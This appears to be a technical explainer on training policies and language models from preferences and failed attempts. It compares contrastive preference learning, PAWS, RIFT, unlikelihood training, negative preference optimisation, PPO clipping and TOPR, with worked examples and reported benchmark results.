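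When transitions are random, the terms no longer cancel. Each step adds the difference between the value of the next state and the value expected before the transition. These differences are due to chance, and their totals rarely match across two trajectories. Suppose a safe action always earns 2, while a gamble earns 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 1.8, but a labeller who always picks the attempt that earned more will choose it in 60% of comparisons. Minimising the loss then puts the gamble's score 0.405 above the safe action's, when it should be 0.2 below.

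Contrastive preference learning avoids this problem if labellers judge decisions by their regret, as the method assumes. They will then prefer the safe action even when the gamble happened to succeed. The same assumption allows the two segments to start in different states and to stop before the task is finished. With labels based on reward, the terms V*(s₀) and V*(s_H) would remain in those cases. Automatic labels, such as whether a program passed its tests, depend on outcomes and therefore partly on luck. Truong and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by running their language-model tools at temperature 0, although web search results can still change between attempts.

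Unequal trajectory lengths are a problem for some versions of the loss. With a reference policy and γ = 1, the derivation holds for complete trajectories of any length. Without a reference policy, a longer trajectory usually has a lower score, because each discrete action adds a negative log-probability. If the policy gives every action a probability of 0.9, a ten-step trajectory scores −1.05 and a twenty-step one scores −2.11. With α = 1, the model then predicts that labellers will choose the shorter trajectory 74% of the time, even if both are equally good. Dividing each score by its trajectory's length removes this bias but leaves the term V*(s₀)(1/H⁻ − 1/H⁺), where H⁺ and H⁻ are the lengths of the better and worse trajectories. With V*(s₀) = 3, H⁺ = 10 and H⁻ = 20, this term is −0.15.

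### One weight for all the steps

Let m, the margin, be the whole expression inside σ. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so for the loss with a reference policy

∇L = −β σ(−m) × [Σ₊ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) − Σ₋ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The reference policy is fixed, so it affects the gradient only through m. Every step of the better trajectory has weight σ(−m), every step of the worse one has weight −σ(−m), and β scales them all equally. In contrastive preference learning, α replaces β, and each step's weight is also multiplied by its discount γᵗ.

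| Margin m | Weight of every step in the pair | Weight of a step in behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 |

Behaviour cloning gives each step a weight of 1 whatever the policy does elsewhere in the trajectory, whereas in the pairwise loss a change at the last step alters the update for the first. In the three-step example, m is log 8 and all six steps have a weight of 1/9. If the policy had given the final action of the worse trajectory a probability of 0.8 as well, m would have been 0 and the six weights would have been 0.5.

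How quickly the weight shrinks depends on β, because m contains β. With β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 4 requires a difference of 40 between the two summed log-ratios. Truong and colleagues use β = 0.001, which requires a difference of 4,000. At that setting the weights stay close to 0.5 for any ordinary pair, so almost every pair keeps contributing to the update.

The updates for steps that both trajectories share cancel out. In the three-step example, if both attempts took the same first two actions in the same states, the updates for those actions are equal and opposite, so only the third action contributes. But after the trajectories diverge, every step gets the full weight, including the good steps of the worse attempt. Comparing individual steps is one way to separate good steps from bad ones, and it belongs with the methods for dividing a trajectory's score.

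Comparisons alone do not help a policy that cannot represent the right behaviour. In the two-step left-or-right example, suppose the memoryless policy goes left with probability p and each success is paired with a failure. The failure, whether left-right or right-left, has log-probability log p + log(1 − p). With α = 1 and no reference policy, the loss is therefore −log p when the success was left-left and −log(1 − p) when it was right-right. This is half the cloning loss on the successful attempts, so if left-left and right-right are equally common, training again produces the 50/50 policy.

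Collecting new pairs from the policy's own attempts changes the result. At p = 0.6, left-left makes up 69% of the successes, so training moves p to 0.69. Repeating the cycle moves p to 0.84 and then 0.96. Cloning only the successes would have the same effect, so the improvement comes from using fresh outcomes, not from the rejected attempts.

### When both log-probabilities fall

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' summed log-probabilities. If the better trajectory's log-probability falls from −40 to −140 and the worse one's from −44 to −144, the loss stays the same, although the policy is now e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce the better one. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* for a loss that uses distances between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Increasing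 the distances for both segments equally leaves their score unchanged, so the policy is not penalized for moving away from even the preferred segment.

Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The labellers compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that nobody judged. Comparisons that covered all three actions would exclude the second policy, because probabilities must add up to one, but real data never cover every action in every state.

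A reference policy does not remove the problem, because its log-probabilities are constants and lowering both sums for the trained policy by 100 still leaves the margin unchanged. The original objective penalises divergence from the reference across everything the policy might do, but the loss evaluates the policy only on recorded pairs. The better trajectory's probability can fall, depending on how training changes the shared weights, and experiments often find that it does.

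One remedy multiplies the worse trajectory's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. An and colleagues introduced this weighting for their distances, and Hejna and colleagues adapted it to log-probabilities:

m = α Σ₊ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − λα Σ₋ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

If α = γ = 1 and the sums are −2 for the better trajectory and −6 for the worse, the loss without λ is 0.018, and it stays there if both sums fall by 4. With λ = 0.5, the margin is −2 + 3 = 1 and the loss is 0.313. If both sums then fall by 4, the margin becomes −6 + 5 = −1 and the loss rises to 1.313. The policy can still reduce the loss by lowering the sums unequally, for example by lowering the better sum by 1 and the worse by more than 2. The weighting therefore discourages downward drift but doesn't limit it.

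The other common remedy adds a cloning loss to the pairwise loss. If the cloning loss has coefficient c and covers the better trajectory, each step of that trajectory has a total weight of βσ(−m) + c. The first term shrinks as the margin m grows, but c stays constant and keeps raising the better trajectory's log-probability. Hejna and colleagues tested a version that clones all the recorded actions, good and bad, and report that the λ weighting worked best in their experiments.

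A developer who also has demonstrations can set a firmer limit. Macuglia and colleagues first clone the expert, then search for a better policy only among those whose trajectory distributions lie within a fixed Hellinger distance of the clone's. That distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their proof covers finite problems in which the learner already knows which features of a trajectory matter to the labeller. Unlike the losses above, their method requires new attempts and comparisons during training.

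### The first experiments on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by a policy that succeeded about half the time and cut 64-step segments from the recordings. To label pairs of segments, they estimated each segment's regret using a second policy, trained with reinforcement learning to a 100% success rate. They built two datasets, one with 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, and another with 20,000 segments and 10,000 labelled pairs.

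With numerical states as input and the larger set of segments, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier offline methods on five of the six tasks. The strongest of those earlier methods, P-IQL, learns a reward model from the comparisons and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With camera images as input, contrastive preference learning beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth when all pairs were labelled, but the two were about equal with 10,000 labels. Contrastive preference learning used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

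The labels in these experiments follow the regret model by construction, so the experiments don't test whether human preferences follow it. Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 labels per dataset. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109.1 and P-IQL scored 88.6. On one walking dataset, P-IQL did better, scoring 71.6 to their method's 48.3. They suggest that the walking labels fit the regret model badly because a single person made them by following fixed rules. Many real labelling projects also give their labellers written rules.

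### PAWS and positive weights

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep the logistic comparison but use it to train a separate model of the advantage. They begin from an ambiguity in the data. A comparison constrains only the sum over a segment, so advantages of 2 and 0 for two steps explain a label just as well as 1 and 1. Most earlier methods nevertheless ask the trained model about single steps when they update the policy. PAWS uses only the sums:

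1. Fit per-step advantages so that the segment with the larger sum A(τ) tends to be the one the labeller preferred.
2. Give each recorded segment the weight w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/T), where T is a temperature.
3. Train the policy by cloning, with every step of a segment multiplied by w(τ).

The weights come from finding the distribution over segments that has the highest average advantage within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data. The solution multiplies each segment's original probability by exp(A(τ)/T). The third step is to fit a policy to that distribution by maximum likelihood.

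Like the pairwise loss, PAWS applies one weight to all the steps of a segment, but its weights are positive and stay fixed while the policy trains. Lowering the log-probability of every recorded segment by the same amount therefore raises the PAWS loss, although it would leave the pairwise loss unchanged. Because its weights are positive, PAWS can only give a bad segment little weight and cannot push the policy away from it.

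The temperature determines how many segments carry substantial weight. Taranovic and colleagues set it by choosing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of segments if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single segment dominates. On MetaWorld, they fixed the effective sample size at 10% of the data. In a test on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a larger share worked better with 50.

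Their main experiment covers ten MetaWorld tasks with ten random seeds. The recordings come from four policies of different quality, and the best of the four supplies the labels. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward model first. The PAWS row is for the version whose advantage model is a transformer.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
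|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| The same, with a reference policy | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did worse than cloning, whether or not it used a reference policy. With 500, it was about ten points better. PAWS had the highest average in both columns, but with 50 comparisons it led Preference Transformer by only 1.5 points. The margins of error on individual tasks with 50 comparisons often exceed five points.

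To isolate the effect of the common weight, Taranovic and colleagues also used the same kind of advantage model to weight each step separately. With 500 comparisons, success fell from 78% to 63% for the transformer and from 78% to 67% for a simpler network. When they trained the transformer on 64-step segments and then updated the policy with shorter pieces, success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8.

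The data make this result more likely, because each segment comes from one policy. Its steps therefore tend to be uniformly good or bad, and one weight for the whole segment suits them. Taranovic and colleagues expect a separate weight for each step to work better when quality varies within a segment, for example when random errors interrupt expert behaviour. Recordings of a human demonstrator who fumbles once and recovers vary in this way.

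They also collected labels from ten people, who each compared 50 pairs on two tasks. On the door-opening task, cloning reached 73.6%, contrastive preference learning 55.6% and the two versions of PAWS 82.2% and 86.0%. On the button task, PAWS reached about 57%, two points above Preference Transformer, a difference within the margin of error. These results suggest that 50 human comparisons are too few for the direct pairwise loss. All of these experiments used simulated robots.

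### When one comparison mixes two criteria

A labeller who compares two drives has to weigh speed against safety and give a single overall preference. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) collect the two judgements separately. Labellers compare segments for task completion and mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Training minimises the contrastive loss with a reference policy while constraining segments marked safe to score high and those marked unsafe to score low.

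Gong and colleagues compared this method with contrastive preference learning trained on overall preferences, using human labels in a driving simulator. Evaluators judged 87% of the new method's drives through an intersection to be safe, compared with 80% for contrastive preference learning. For U-turns, the figures were 83% and 73%. Evaluators also rated the new method's task completion slightly higher. Each figure appears to be based on about 30 drives, so the differences amount to two or three drives per task. A safety improvement is plausible because people can prefer an unsafe but fast segment overall, and training on that preference raises the probability of all the segment's actions.

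### Whole-trajectory comparisons for language agents

In 2024 Song and colleagues applied the trajectory loss to language agents in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation. They first trained the agent to clone expert trajectories, then let it attempt the training tasks and paired its failed attempts with the expert's successful ones. They trained the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, then repeated the cycle with new attempts. Unlike cloning, the method gives the agent examples of its own mistakes, and it does so without requiring an expert to label each state.

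Truong and colleagues draw both members of each pair from the current agent. In training, a 7-billion-parameter model plans up to three turns, using tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and makes four attempts at each query. GPT-4o judges whether each final answer is correct, and tool calls and extra turns incur small deductions. The attempts with the highest and lowest scores form the pair. Because of the deductions, two correct attempts can also form a pair, and training then favours the one with smaller deductions.

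The results below are accuracies on two sets of search questions (Bamboogle and 2Wiki), a test for general assistants (GAIA) and competition mathematics (AIME24).

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.4% | 32.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Trajectory-level preference optimisation | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
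| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |

Whole-trajectory comparisons improved the agent by 1.5 to 4.1 points on the first three tests and by 13.3 points on the last, which has only 30 problems. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less reliable, because the same paper elsewhere lists supervised fine-tuning's accuracy on Bamboogle as 12.0%.

Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives every step of an attempt the same outcome-based score, did better on all four tests by 8 to 16 points. This is notable because Truong and colleagues prove that the two methods have closely related gradients. For K attempts at one query, of which m⁺ succeed and m⁻ fail, the unclipped update of the reinforcement-learning method is

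(√(m⁺m⁻)/K) × [average of ∇log π(τ) over the successes − average over the failures]

Preference optimisation uses the same differences between a success and a failure, but weights them by βσ(−m). With one success in four attempts, the first formula gives a weight of 0.433 however far apart the log-probabilities already are. The proof shows that both methods push each pair in the same direction, but not that they reach the same policy. The pairwise method also used only two of the four attempts. Adding comparisons between individual steps raised its accuracy to 76.0% on Bamboogle and 36.2% on GAIA, so much of its shortfall came from dividing credit too coarsely within each attempt.

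## Lowering the probability of bad trajectories without divergence

A pairwise loss needs a better attempt to compare with each worse one, but many logs contain failures with no matching success, such as wrong answers to a problem the model has never solved. Simply reversing the sign of the cloning loss, so that training lowers log π(a|s) at every step of a failure, does not work on recorded data. A log-probability cannot rise above 0, where the action is certain, but it has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

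### A score with no minimum

Give each recorded trajectory τ a reward R(τ) of 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. Let μ be the policy that produced the recordings, and let π(τ) be the product of the trained policy's action probabilities along τ. With the sign reversed for failures, training maximises

J = Σ μ(τ) log π(τ) over successes − Σ μ(τ) log π(τ) over failures

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, obtain this objective by applying REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, to another policy's data without correction. The first sum cannot exceed zero. The second, which J subtracts, falls without limit as the probability of any one failure approaches zero, so J has no maximum and no policy is optimal.

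Even a single failure can dominate the objective. If a log contains 999 successes and one failure, all equally weighted, lowering the failure's log-probability by 10,000 would outweigh a drop of 10 in the log-probability of every success, even though that drop would make each success about 22,000 times less probable.

A single step is also enough to make a trajectory's log-probability diverge. The three-step trajectory with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a log-probability of −1.02. With the first two probabilities unchanged, the total falls to −14.6 if the third falls to one in a million, and to minus infinity if the third reaches zero.

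J becomes unbounded when the weights of some action in a given state add up to a negative total. If the same action in the same state led to success seven times and to failure three times, its weights add up to +4 and training raises its probability. Long written answers rarely repeat word for word, so almost every wrong answer contains an action with a negative total.

The problem is worse with continuous actions. If a robot's policy is a normal distribution of fixed width, lowering the log-density of a recorded joint angle moves the predicted angle away from it. Each update is proportional to the distance between the two angles, so the distance grows exponentially with training time until the arm reaches a physical limit.

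### Three penalties on one logit

How fast training lowers an action's probability p depends on which function of p it minimises. If the action has logit z and all other logits are held fixed, the push is the amount by which one gradient step of size 1 lowers z.

| Quantity minimised | Push on z | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
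| p | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

When training minimises log p, the push grows towards 1 as the action disappears. For small p, log p is nearly equal to z plus a constant, so it falls by about 1 per unit of training time (the number of updates times the step size). In the other two rows the push is roughly p itself, which is proportional to e^z. Solving dz/dt = −e^z gives z = −log t plus a constant, so log p falls only logarithmically. Starting from p = 0.5 with a single alternative action, log p reaches these values:

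| Quantity minimised | After 10 units | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | −9.0 | −99.0 | −999.0 |
| −log(1 − p) | −2.3 | −4.6 | −6.9 |
| p | −2.0 | −4.5 | −6.9 |

After 1,000 units the action still has a probability of about 0.001 in the last two rows, and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ in the first.

The last two losses are bounded below, but they do not bound the log-probability, because both reach their minimum of zero only at p = 0, where log p is minus infinity. Their advantage is that their gradient with respect to the weights shrinks as p approaches 0. When a network shares its weights across all states, this lets the other examples determine the weights, whereas a constant gradient would keep changing them long after the bad action has stopped occurring.

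The same arithmetic explains why reinforcement learning can safely lower log-probabilities on fresh data. An action with probability p makes up a share p of the policy's own samples, and each appearance pushes its logit down by 1 − p. The average push is therefore p(1 − p), the same as if training minimised p. Le Roux and colleagues likewise explain that training on fresh data does not diverge because the policy is unlikely to sample a low-probability trajectory. This protection weakens when a program reuses its samples, because it trains on a failure in a stored batch at every pass, however improbable that failure has become.

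### Leaving the failures out

The simplest remedy is to clone the successes and discard everything else. The objective is then an ordinary log-likelihood with a maximum, and training is stable. However, this can discard most of the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sampled 32,000 answers to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 65% of them were wrong. On the hardest problems, where a model most needs to improve, there may be no correct answers to clone.

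Le Roux and colleagues measured the effect of discarding incorrect answers by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own answers to GSM8K. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on all the answers with their method. Most of the difference came from questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly.

An experiment in drug design seems to show the opposite. Wa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*, trained generators to propose molecules similar in 3D shape to a known drug compound. They kept a store of the best molecules found so far and fine-tuned the generator on it. For one generator, giving every stored molecule the same positive weight led to an average similarity of 0.689 for the best 1,000 molecules. Signed weights, which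 were negative for molecules scoring below the store's average, led to 0.616.

The signed version, however, used negative examples that were among the best molecules anyone had found, so training pushed the generator away from good designs. These examples also stayed in the store from one round to the next, which is the condition for divergence. When Wa and colleagues instead applied signed weights to each round's new molecules, using two other generators, the results differed by only about 0.002 from those with the negative weights set to zero. Discarding failures is therefore a sound default when the data are old or the scores distinguish good examples from very good ones, but this experiment does not show that failures carry no information.

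### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced for language models in 2020, replaces the signed loss on each unwanted token with

L = −log(1 − π(a|s))

The unlikelihood objective maximises the log-likelihood of doing anything other than a. It requires neither a reference policy nor a successful trajectory to pair with the failed one, and the table of pushes shows that its push on a token shrinks toward zero as the token becomes improbable.

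Two recent papers nevertheless warn against it. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative Self-Distillation* that the gradient explodes on tokens to which the model gives a probability near one. Liu and colleagues also reject it, citing unstable gradients as this probability approaches one, but give no measurements.

The loss, −log(1 − p), grows without limit as p, the probability of the unwanted action, approaches 1, but its gradient on the logits stays bounded. At p = 0.999999, the loss is 13.8. The slope of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the slope of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so the gradient on that logit is p. An appendix by Pei and colleagues contains the same result for the unwanted token's logit. For any other action j, the gradient is −p × π(j)/(1 − p). The probabilities of the other actions add up to 1 − p, so their gradients add up to −p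 and none exceeds p in size. No component of the gradient is therefore larger than 1 in size, which is also the limit for an ordinary cloning step on a word the model did not expect.

Rounding could still produce the failures that developers see. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. A program that computes p first and then takes log(1 − p) gets an infinite loss and an undefined gradient. Computing the logarithm from the logits avoids this:

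log(1 − p) = log Σⱼ≠ₐ exp(zⱼ) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A better objection to unlikelihood training is that it pushes hardest on the tokens a language model predicts with great confidence, and most of these are punctuation, word endings and set phrases, which appear in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a wrong answer has 190 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, and 10 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, where the reasoning could have gone another way. The table gives the total push on each group. Its last row shows Pei and colleagues' variant, which passes the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid.

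| Loss on each token | Total push, 190 confident tokens | Total push, 10 uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| log p | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| −log(1 − p) | 188.1 | 3.0 |
| p | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1/(2 − p) | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Unlikelihood training puts 98% of its total push on the confident tokens. The sigmoid variant, whose push is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², nearly eliminates the push on those tokens but also weakens it on the uncertain ones. In this example, simply minimising p divides the push between the two more sensibly.

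Pei and colleagues therefore also select which tokens to penalise. They run the original model twice on each of the student's answers, once with the plain question and once with an added instruction to reason carelessly. The penalty on a token is proportional to how much the careless instruction raises its probability, and is zero if the probability does not rise. A comma is about as likely either way, so it receives almost no penalty. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for one with 4 billion and 6.0 for one with 8 billion. Replacing the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well on the 4-billion model, so the gain may not depend on identifying flawed reasoning.

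### Keeping the policy near a reference

The same experiments show that a bounded penalty can still fail even when the student generates new answers throughout training. The full loss of Pei and colleagues includes a small term that keeps the student close to the original model. When they removed this term, the student drifted far from that model and training collapsed after about 120 steps.

With the extra term, the loss on a token is

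G/(2 − p) + α p_ref log(p_ref/p)

where G is the increase in probability under the careless instruction, p_ref is the original model's probability and α is 0.01. The second term grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the token's probability now has a minimum above zero. If G = 0.2 and p_ref = 0.3, and nothing else affects the token, its probability settles at about 0.057. Here the log-probability is bounded as well as the loss.

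Adding a similar term to the signed loss is less reliable, and its effect depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from μ to π averages over the recorded data and contains −μ(τ) log π(τ) for every recorded trajectory. Adding it with a coefficient k changes a failure's weight from −1 to k − 1. If k is below 1, the objective is still unbounded, and at k = 1 the failure has zero weight. The divergence usually used as a penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own samples instead. It stays finite when a recorded failure's probability reaches zero, so no coefficient can offset the unlimited gain from the signed loss.

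### RIFT's linear penalty

Liu and colleagues keep the log-loss for successes and minimise the probability itself for failures:

L = −E₊[r log π(y|x)] − E₋[r π(y|x)]

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and E₊ and E₋ are averages over correct and incorrect answers. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for an incorrect one. An incorrect answer therefore contributes between −0.2 and 0 to the average of rπ, so the loss cannot diverge to minus infinity.

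They argue against the signed loss on the grounds that its gradient explodes as a failure becomes improbable. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds |r| in magnitude, for the same reason as in cloning. Signed training fails because the gradient on the logit never fades, even when the failure is already very unlikely.

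If π(y|x) is the probability of a complete answer, a long failed answer has almost no effect on training. An answer with 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the push on every token is proportional to this number. The appendix by Liu and colleagues discusses the penalty token by token, which avoids the problem and gives each token a push of |r|p(1 − p).

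The RIFT experiments used three Qwen models and eight sampled answers to each problem. The problems were either 3,000 from MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems, or 4,000 from NuminaMath, a larger collection. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | Correct answers only | Direct preference optimisation | RIFT |
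|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT had the highest average in every row. It also needed about 20 GB of memory on the smallest model, compared with 43 GB for direct preference optimisation, because it keeps no reference policy.

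It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the failures. The runs on correct answers alone used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, so the comparison changes both the data and the learning rate. Changing r for failures from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 altered the average by less than one point, which could mean either that the penalty works across this range or that it has little effect. For Qwen3-1.7B on NuminaMath, a reweighted form of cloning that used only the reference solutions reached 42.6%.

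### Negative preference optimisation

The penalties so far can treat each token separately. Negative preference optimisation, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make models forget selected training data, scores the whole unwanted text:

L = (2/β) log(1 + (π(τ)/π_ref(τ))^β)

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation without the better trajectory, apart from a constant factor. Differentiating it gives every step of τ the same weight,

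w = 2σ(β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)))

where σ is again the logistic function. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two policies agree, and shrinks as the trajectory becomes less probable than it was under the reference. With β = 0.1, it is 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 10 and 0.04 once it has fallen by 40.

The slower descent follows directly. For a trajectory that is already improbable, the signed loss lowers log π(τ) by about 1 per unit of training time, treating the trajectory as a single action. Negative preference optimisation lowers it by w. Solving the resulting equation gives these total falls:

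| Loss | After 10 units | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log-likelihood | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negative preference optimisation, β = 0.1 | 7.9 | 29 | 53 |
| Negative preference optimisation, β = 1 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

The fall eventually becomes logarithmic for any positive β. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 for longer and the method approaches the signed loss, so a small β offers little protection in a long training run. As with unlikelihood training, the loss is bounded below but the log-probability is not. The method also needs the reference policy's probability for every unwanted text. Comparing with the reference removes the difficulty with long answers, because w starts at 1 however small π(τ) is.

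### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, stops the push altogether once a probability has changed enough. Let x = π(τ)/μ(τ) be the importance ratio. PPO maximises the average of

min(x R(τ), clip(x, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) R(τ))

where clip replaces x by the nearer limit if x lies outside the range. For a failure with R = −1, this expression equals −max(x, 1 − ε). Training lowers x until it reaches 1 − ε, and below that the expression is constant and the gradient is zero. With the usual ε of 0.2, a failure is pushed down only until it is 20% less probable than when the policy generated it. Updates for other trajectories can still lower it further through the shared weights, and clipping does nothing to pull it back.

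PPO's clipping slows progress on a fixed batch. Reducing a failure's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 by 20% per round takes 28 rounds, each with fresh samples. In the GSM8K experiments of Le Roux and colleagues, which used one set of samples for the whole run, most examples soon left the permitted range and PPO stopped improving.

### Truncated importance ratios in TOPR

Le Roux and colleagues propose a method, TOPR, that lets the push on a failure fade without cutting it off. Its update is

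Σ₊ μ(τ) R(τ) ∇log π(τ) + Σ₋ μ(τ) min(x, 1) R(τ) ∇log π(τ)

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ now run over successful and failed trajectories. A success has the same weight as in cloning. A failure starts with a weight of 1, and the weight then falls in proportion to its probability. Once a failure is half as probable as it was under μ, its weight is 0.5.

When the ratio x is below 1, TOPR's update for a failure is the gradient of x, so its penalty is linear like RIFT's, but divided by μ(τ). The division matters for long answers because it raises the initial weight of a 200-token failure from 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. But x still falls quickly in long answers, dropping to 0.018 for that failure if every token becomes 2% less probable.

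Le Roux and colleagues compare methods by the weights they give to successes and failures:

| Method | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Bounded objective | Low variance | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full importance ratio | x | x | Yes | No | No |
| Truncated ratio | min(x, 1) | min(x, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
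| TOPR | 1 | min(x, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A failure's weight must be able to reach zero, because any positive lower limit, even 0.01, provably makes the objective unbounded again. The weight also needs an upper limit, because a single failure with a ratio of 50 could otherwise dominate an update. For a success, if the weight is proportional to x, a good answer that training has accidentally made a thousand times less probable gets a weight of 0.001, and the policy recovers very slowly. A constant weight of 1 gives that answer the full cloning update.

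### What a baseline does on fixed data

Policy-gradient programs usually subtract a number c, the baseline, from every reward. On fresh data, this reduces the randomness of the update without changing its average, so the usual choice is the average reward. Le Roux and colleagues show that on fixed data the baseline changes the objective. With the signed log-likelihood, the objective being maximised gains a term equal to c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ to π. A negative c therefore keeps the policy π near μ, and a positive c pushes it away.

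With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline c, successes have a weight of 1 − c and failures a weight of −(1 + c). At c = −1 the weights are 2 and 0, so making the signed objective safe through the baseline alone amounts to discarding the failures.

TOPR is stable without such a baseline, so c becomes a way to set the balance between successes and failures. If a share q of the data are successes, their effective share is

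q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 + c))

If half of a dataset is correct and c = 0.8, the effective share is 10%. If the baseline is the average reward, c = 2q − 1 and the formula gives exactly 50% for any mixed dataset.

That turned out to be too high. Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K training sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline c so that the effective share of correct answers ranged from 1% to 100%. On both sets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The optimum was similar on MATH. Accuracy was slightly higher when the effective share came from the mix of answers in the data than when it came from the baseline.

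When failures outweigh successes by too much, training lowers the probability of nearly everything in the dataset, including the correct answers. TOPR recovered from this when the effective share of successes was low, but a variant that also applied the truncated ratio to successes did not. With a better balance, the two methods performed almost equally, and the variant reached a slightly higher peak.

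### Results on GSM8K and MATH

For the main comparison, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 write 16 answers to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, then trained it on those answers once, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. With the signed log-likelihood, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. Direct preference optimisation performed well, but TOPR reached clearly higher accuracy.

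Part of TOPR's gain came from learning the required format. The grading program looks for the words "The answer is", and about 12% of the original model's answers lacked them. Of the four methods, only TOPR reduced this share significantly. On MATH, with 32 sampled answers per question, TOPR nearly doubled the share of questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt.

Truncating the importance ratios mattered less than the theory suggests. Untruncated ratios did as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, where about a third of the answers were wrong and training scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and the gradient limit to 100, untruncated ratios left 31% of the answers invalid, worse than the original model. TOPR also did worse than in the standard set-up, but it still improved on the original model.

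They then repeated the cycle of sampling and training several times. Because the model soon answered most questions correctly, they sampled 64 answers per question, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were still scarce.

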